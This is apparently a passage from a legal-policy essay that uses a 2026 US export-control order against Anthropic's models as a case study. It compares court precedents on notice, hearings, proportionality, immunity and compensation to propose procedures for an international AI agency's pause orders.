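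### Did Commerce have the power?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Such an "is informed" letter goes privately to one company and takes effect immediately. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited this risk for China and Russia, but Bloomberg reported that it gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, so it apparently named a legal ground without the supporting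 facts.

It is harder to say whether someone who types a question to a model in California has received an export. The user receives the model's answer but not its weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill to extend the law to remote access was still before Congress. The department could reply that users can ask a model enough questions to train a copy on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the regulations already exempt some compiled software from the same rule even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's legal framework at least plausible, since some of a model's answers might be controlled technology.

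No court resolved this. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions companies normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or clearly outside the statute, but judges rarely accept the second argument. Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and told the court that its losses were "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the company dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls.

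Anthropic negotiated instead, promising to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls and set no criteria for doing so, and that its letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

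### Notice, reasons and evidence

A developer cannot answer an accusation it has not seen. In June, Anthropic had to work out which report had caused the order and then guess which part of the report worried officials. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the government had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, from Rep. Liccardo's office). They also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and the public, as they believed section 4817 required. Kessler answered in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that "is informed" letters do not require such review.

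American courts expect more than this even in national security cases. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell four wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had violated the company's right to due process under the Fifth Amendment. Before taking the property, officials should have told Ralls what they intended to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, though they could keep the classified evidence secret.

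An AI agency would often have evidence it cannot hand over, such as intelligence from a member state or a jailbreak that still works on other models. British courts use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue for the excluded party but cannot discuss the material with that party. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009, in a case about detained terrorism suspects, that this is fair only if the person knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A suitable minimum for an AI agency might be to tell the developer which model is concerned, what behaviour the agency fears, and which test or incident revealed it. Anthropic could have answered the Amazon report properly with that information.

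### A hearing before or after the order

Another dispute between Anthropic and the government shows how little procedural protection a court may require. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's models from its supply chain because the company would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary used a shortened procedure after finding an urgent national security interest. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told the company its decision and reasons and let it contest them.

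By that standard, an AI agency could act before hearing from the developer, as long as it gave the developer a hearing soon afterward. The same judges had refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the case, because they saw the company's losses as mainly financial (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). A developer could expect the same answer if it asked to have its idle chips back during its case. A month before the appeals ruling, a judge in California had found the Pentagon's measures illegal under a narrower statute (Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

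U.S. coal mining law is a closer model for a pause order. Under a 1977 statute, federal inspectors must immediately stop surface mining that puts the public in imminent danger. The operator gets no hearing first, but it can ask for temporary relief and must receive an answer within five days. The order lapses after 30 days unless officials hold a hearing at or near the mine. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the system in 1981.

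The later hearing has to come quickly enough to matter. In 1976 New York suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. Three years later, the US Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing but had to offer a prompt one afterwards. Otherwise a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified, which is much the same as what happened in Anthropic's 18 days.

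### Was the order broader than necessary?

Under EU law and many national constitutions, a restriction must be proportionate. It must serve a legitimate aim, go no further than that aim requires, and not cause harm out of proportion to the benefit. Commerce feared a few foreign governments and a jailbreak of one model, but its order covered two models and every foreign national, including those from allied countries. A reviewer might have asked Commerce to block only hacking tasks while Anthropic worked on a fix. Anthropic later trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Training it took about two weeks, so officials could argue that nothing narrower was available on the first evening.

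The Cato Institute made a related complaint that, if the danger was a model's ability to find software flaws, other companies' models could find the same ones, yet the government did not restrict them. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. A neutral expert could easily have tested that claim. Equal treatment would matter even more at an international agency, where governments with their own AI companies might vote on whether to stop a foreign competitor's work.

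### What may a company refuse to say?

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the leading European case on self-incrimination, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove its guilt. But the company does not have to admit the breach, because the European Commission must prove it. The Commission had ordered Orkem, a French chemical company it suspected of joining a plastics cartel, to answer a list of questions. The Court struck down those that asked Orkem, in effect, to confess to fixing prices.

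Under the same rule, an AI agency could ask how much computing power a training run used and who learned of an incident, but not why the company had broken the treaty. American companies have even less protection, since the Supreme Court decided in 1906 that the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination does not extend to corporations.

A developer's employees do have the right not to incriminate themselves, but in *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that fear of prosecution in a foreign country does not normally entitle someone to stay silent. A Californian engineer might therefore have to answer an agency's questions even if another member state could use the answers in a criminal case. The treaty should forbid member states from using answers this way, because engineers would otherwise say as little as possible.

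The confidentiality of legal advice is another point of conflict. In 2003 Commission officials searching Akzo Nobel's offices near Manchester found emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer. The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that such emails are not privileged in EU competition cases, because in-house lawyers are not independent enough. An earlier ruling had limited the privilege to outside lawyers qualified in Europe, so advice from a San Francisco law firm might not qualify. American law protects advice from both in-house lawyers and outside firms, but it does not protect the underlying facts, so a developer could not hide test results by having a lawyer collect them.

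### Kadi and the cost of denying a hearing

Courts may refuse to carry out an international body's decisions if it gives companies no hearing. This happened to the UN Security Council. In October 2001 a sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN list. Nobody told him what the evidence was, and he had no court where he could contest the UN's decision.

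He challenged the EU regulation instead. In September 2008 the Court of Justice annulled it as far as it concerned him. The Court held that every EU law must respect fundamental rights, including one that carries out a Security Council resolution, though it did not claim to review the Security Council itself. It accepted that officials could freeze his money without warning, since he might otherwise have moved it. But it held that they should have given him reasons soon afterwards so that he could defend himself.

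The Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistake. The Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again. In July 2013 the Court ruled for him a second time. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis. The EU had produced no evidence for any of them. By then the UN had taken Kadi off its list, 11 years after adding him.

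Embarrassed by the litigation, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009, an independent official who reviews requests to leave the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments and two more discussing it with the petitioner, then makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee votes to keep the name listed or one of them refers the case to the Council. In the five years that the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost served as the first Ombudsperson, governments never overturned a recommendation.

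An AI agency could borrow the idea of a neutral recommendation that stands unless governments agree to reject it. It would need a much faster version, because the Ombudsperson's process can take eight months. The Ombudsperson also does not handle most other UN sanctions lists and cannot award compensation or order governments to share evidence. In the 2013 judgment, the Court of Justice still did not consider the UN procedure a substitute for a court.

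*Kadi* gives the agency's members a practical reason to treat developers fairly, because on the indirect route judges can review the national order under their own constitution. A pause order based on secret evidence might be valid under the treaty and still fail before the EU's Court of Justice. The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly in 2016 that Switzerland should have let an Iraqi man show that his UN listing was arbitrary before confiscating his assets.

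### Where could a developer sue the agency?

The agency would probably be immune from a developer's lawsuit. States usually protect international organisations from lawsuits in national courts so that no single member can control them through its judges. *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) concerned two British computer programmers who had worked for years at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt through outside firms. They claimed that German law made them the agency's employees, but the German courts dismissed the case because the agency was immune.

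The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, mainly because the programmers had reasonable alternatives. They could have gone to the agency's own appeals board or sued the firms that supplied them. Some lawyers concluded that an organisation without an internal court might lose its immunity in Europe. The court weakened that argument in 2013, when it upheld the UN's immunity from a lawsuit by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had no alternative.

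American law is slightly more open to suits against international organisations. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers sued, saying that the plant had polluted their water and air. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover commercial activity in the United States. The fishermen and farmers still lost, because lower courts found that their claim was really about conduct in India.

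*Jam* would help a company sue the agency for unpaid office rent. It would not help much against a pause order, because ordering a developer to stop work is a governmental act rather than a commercial one. The Court also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can give it wider immunity, and governments would almost certainly include such a provision in an AI treaty.

The developer also could not go to the International Court of Justice, where only states can bring cases. It could ask its government to complain on its behalf, but that would not help if the government supported the order. If the Secretary of Commerce had adopted the order, the developer could sue the Secretary in an American court. But the court could not make an international agency with immunity produce its evidence, and Congress might exempt the order from ordinary judicial review, as it has done with export controls.

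The agency needs its own tribunal. States have accepted one for private companies dealing with the seabed authority, and the World Bank has built something similar without a court created by treaty. If the Bank's investigators accuse a contractor of fraud, a Bank officer reviews the evidence and can immediately suspend the company from new Bank-financed contracts. The company receives the accusation and the evidence, and can then take the case to a Sanctions Board whose members come from outside the Bank. An AI tribunal would need technical experts as well as lawyers, and its judges should have long fixed terms so that no government could threaten to replace them over a single case.

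### Who pays for a mistaken pause?

A developer that wins its case may still not recover its losses. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could produce metals for the war. The owners later claimed compensation for a taking of their property. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the government had only stopped the owners from using the mines for a time and had not taken them over. A government could make the same argument about a data centre left idle by an order.

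EU law allows compensation for unlawful decisions but makes it hard to get. In 2001 the Commission blocked the French electrical company Schneider's merger with its rival Legrand. The EU's courts annulled the decision because the Commission had not told Schneider clearly about one of its objections. By then Schneider had agreed to sell Legrand, and it claimed €1.66 billion in damages. In 2009 the Court of Justice limited the award to some of the costs of the reopened merger procedure, because Schneider could not prove that a fair hearing would have saved the deal.

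An AI treaty could be more generous by having the agency's members pay for idle chips whenever a suspicion turned out to be wrong. They could compensate the developer fully for lost sales only if the agency had no reasonable grounds or hid evidence that favoured the developer. Members could afford to pay for idle chips, since leaving 10,000 idle for 18 days costs about $8.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. A developer with sales of €10 billion a year would lose about €490 million in sales if it had to stop selling for the same period, and having to cover such losses after every mistaken suspicion might make members afraid to order a pause.

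Customers would be harder to compensate. Legion had done nothing wrong and was not the target of the order, but neither the letter that imposed the controls nor the one that lifted them provided for its losses. The agency could at least let affected customers submit evidence. That evidence might persuade it to allow a transition period for hospitals or other essential users.

### How would other rules have changed June 2026?

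There is a good case for acting before a hearing. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes this as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Suppose a wrongful five-day suspension costs $100 million, while a real attack in those five days would cost $10 billion. Suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is more than about 1%. But the cost of a mistake rises every day, and more evidence becomes available to correct it, so the case for suspending without a hearing is much weaker on Wednesday than it was on Friday night.

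If the law had required a judge to approve the order first, officials would have had to find a judge on the Friday afternoon. They had known about the jailbreak since the previous evening and were already on the phone to the company, so a short hearing was possible. The judge would probably have asked for the Amazon report and for an explanation of why remote use is an export. Either request could have led to a narrower order or none. But a judge with only an hour to read might have deferred to the government. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak. If they were right, a cautious judge who waited until Monday could have done real damage.

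With review required within five days, as in the coal mining law, the government could still have switched Fable off on 12 June, but both sides would have been before a judge by 17 June. By then Anthropic's engineers had met Commerce officials, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter supporting the company. A judge who agreed with the letter could have ended the suspension 13 days earlier. Otherwise, the judge could have set it to end when the new classifier was ready, which would at least have given the company a definite target. This seems the best of the three options for a pause.

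The effect of automatic expiry would have depended on the deadline. A 30-day rule, like the one for emergency limits in the MIRI draft, would not have ended the controls any sooner, because the order would have lasted until 12 July and the controls ended on 30 June. Under a 14-day limit, like that on an American temporary restraining order, the order would have lapsed on 26 June. Commerce might have renewed it, but only by making a new decision and explaining it. A deadline would also have strengthened Anthropic's position in the negotiations, since it would not have faced an indefinite ban while it discussed how much access the government would get to its future models.

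These rules can work together. An agency could order an immediate pause, give written reasons within 24 hours and appear before a judge within five days. The pause would end after 14 days unless the judge extended it.

Many officials would object that a rich developer will use every one of these rights to delay, disputing each document and appealing each ruling while it finishes its training run. That would be a sensible strategy under Euratom's rules, where an appeal suspends a sanction. But if a pause stays in force during an appeal, delay mostly hurts the developer, and the agency has less reason to hurry. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic had lasted 206 days when the appeals court ruled on it, and Intel needed 13 years to overturn a €1.06 billion EU competition fine. An expiry date is useful because it gives the agency a reason to avoid delay too.

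Access orders need different treatment, because an inspector cannot forget a trade secret after reading it. But delay does help the developer here, since it might delete its logs during the dispute. European competition officials have a partial solution for documents that a company says are privileged, which is to seal them in an envelope until judges decide. An AI agency could have a neutral custodian copy the disputed logs immediately and keep them sealed until a similar ruling. For model weights, the custodian could seal a copy on the developer's premises.
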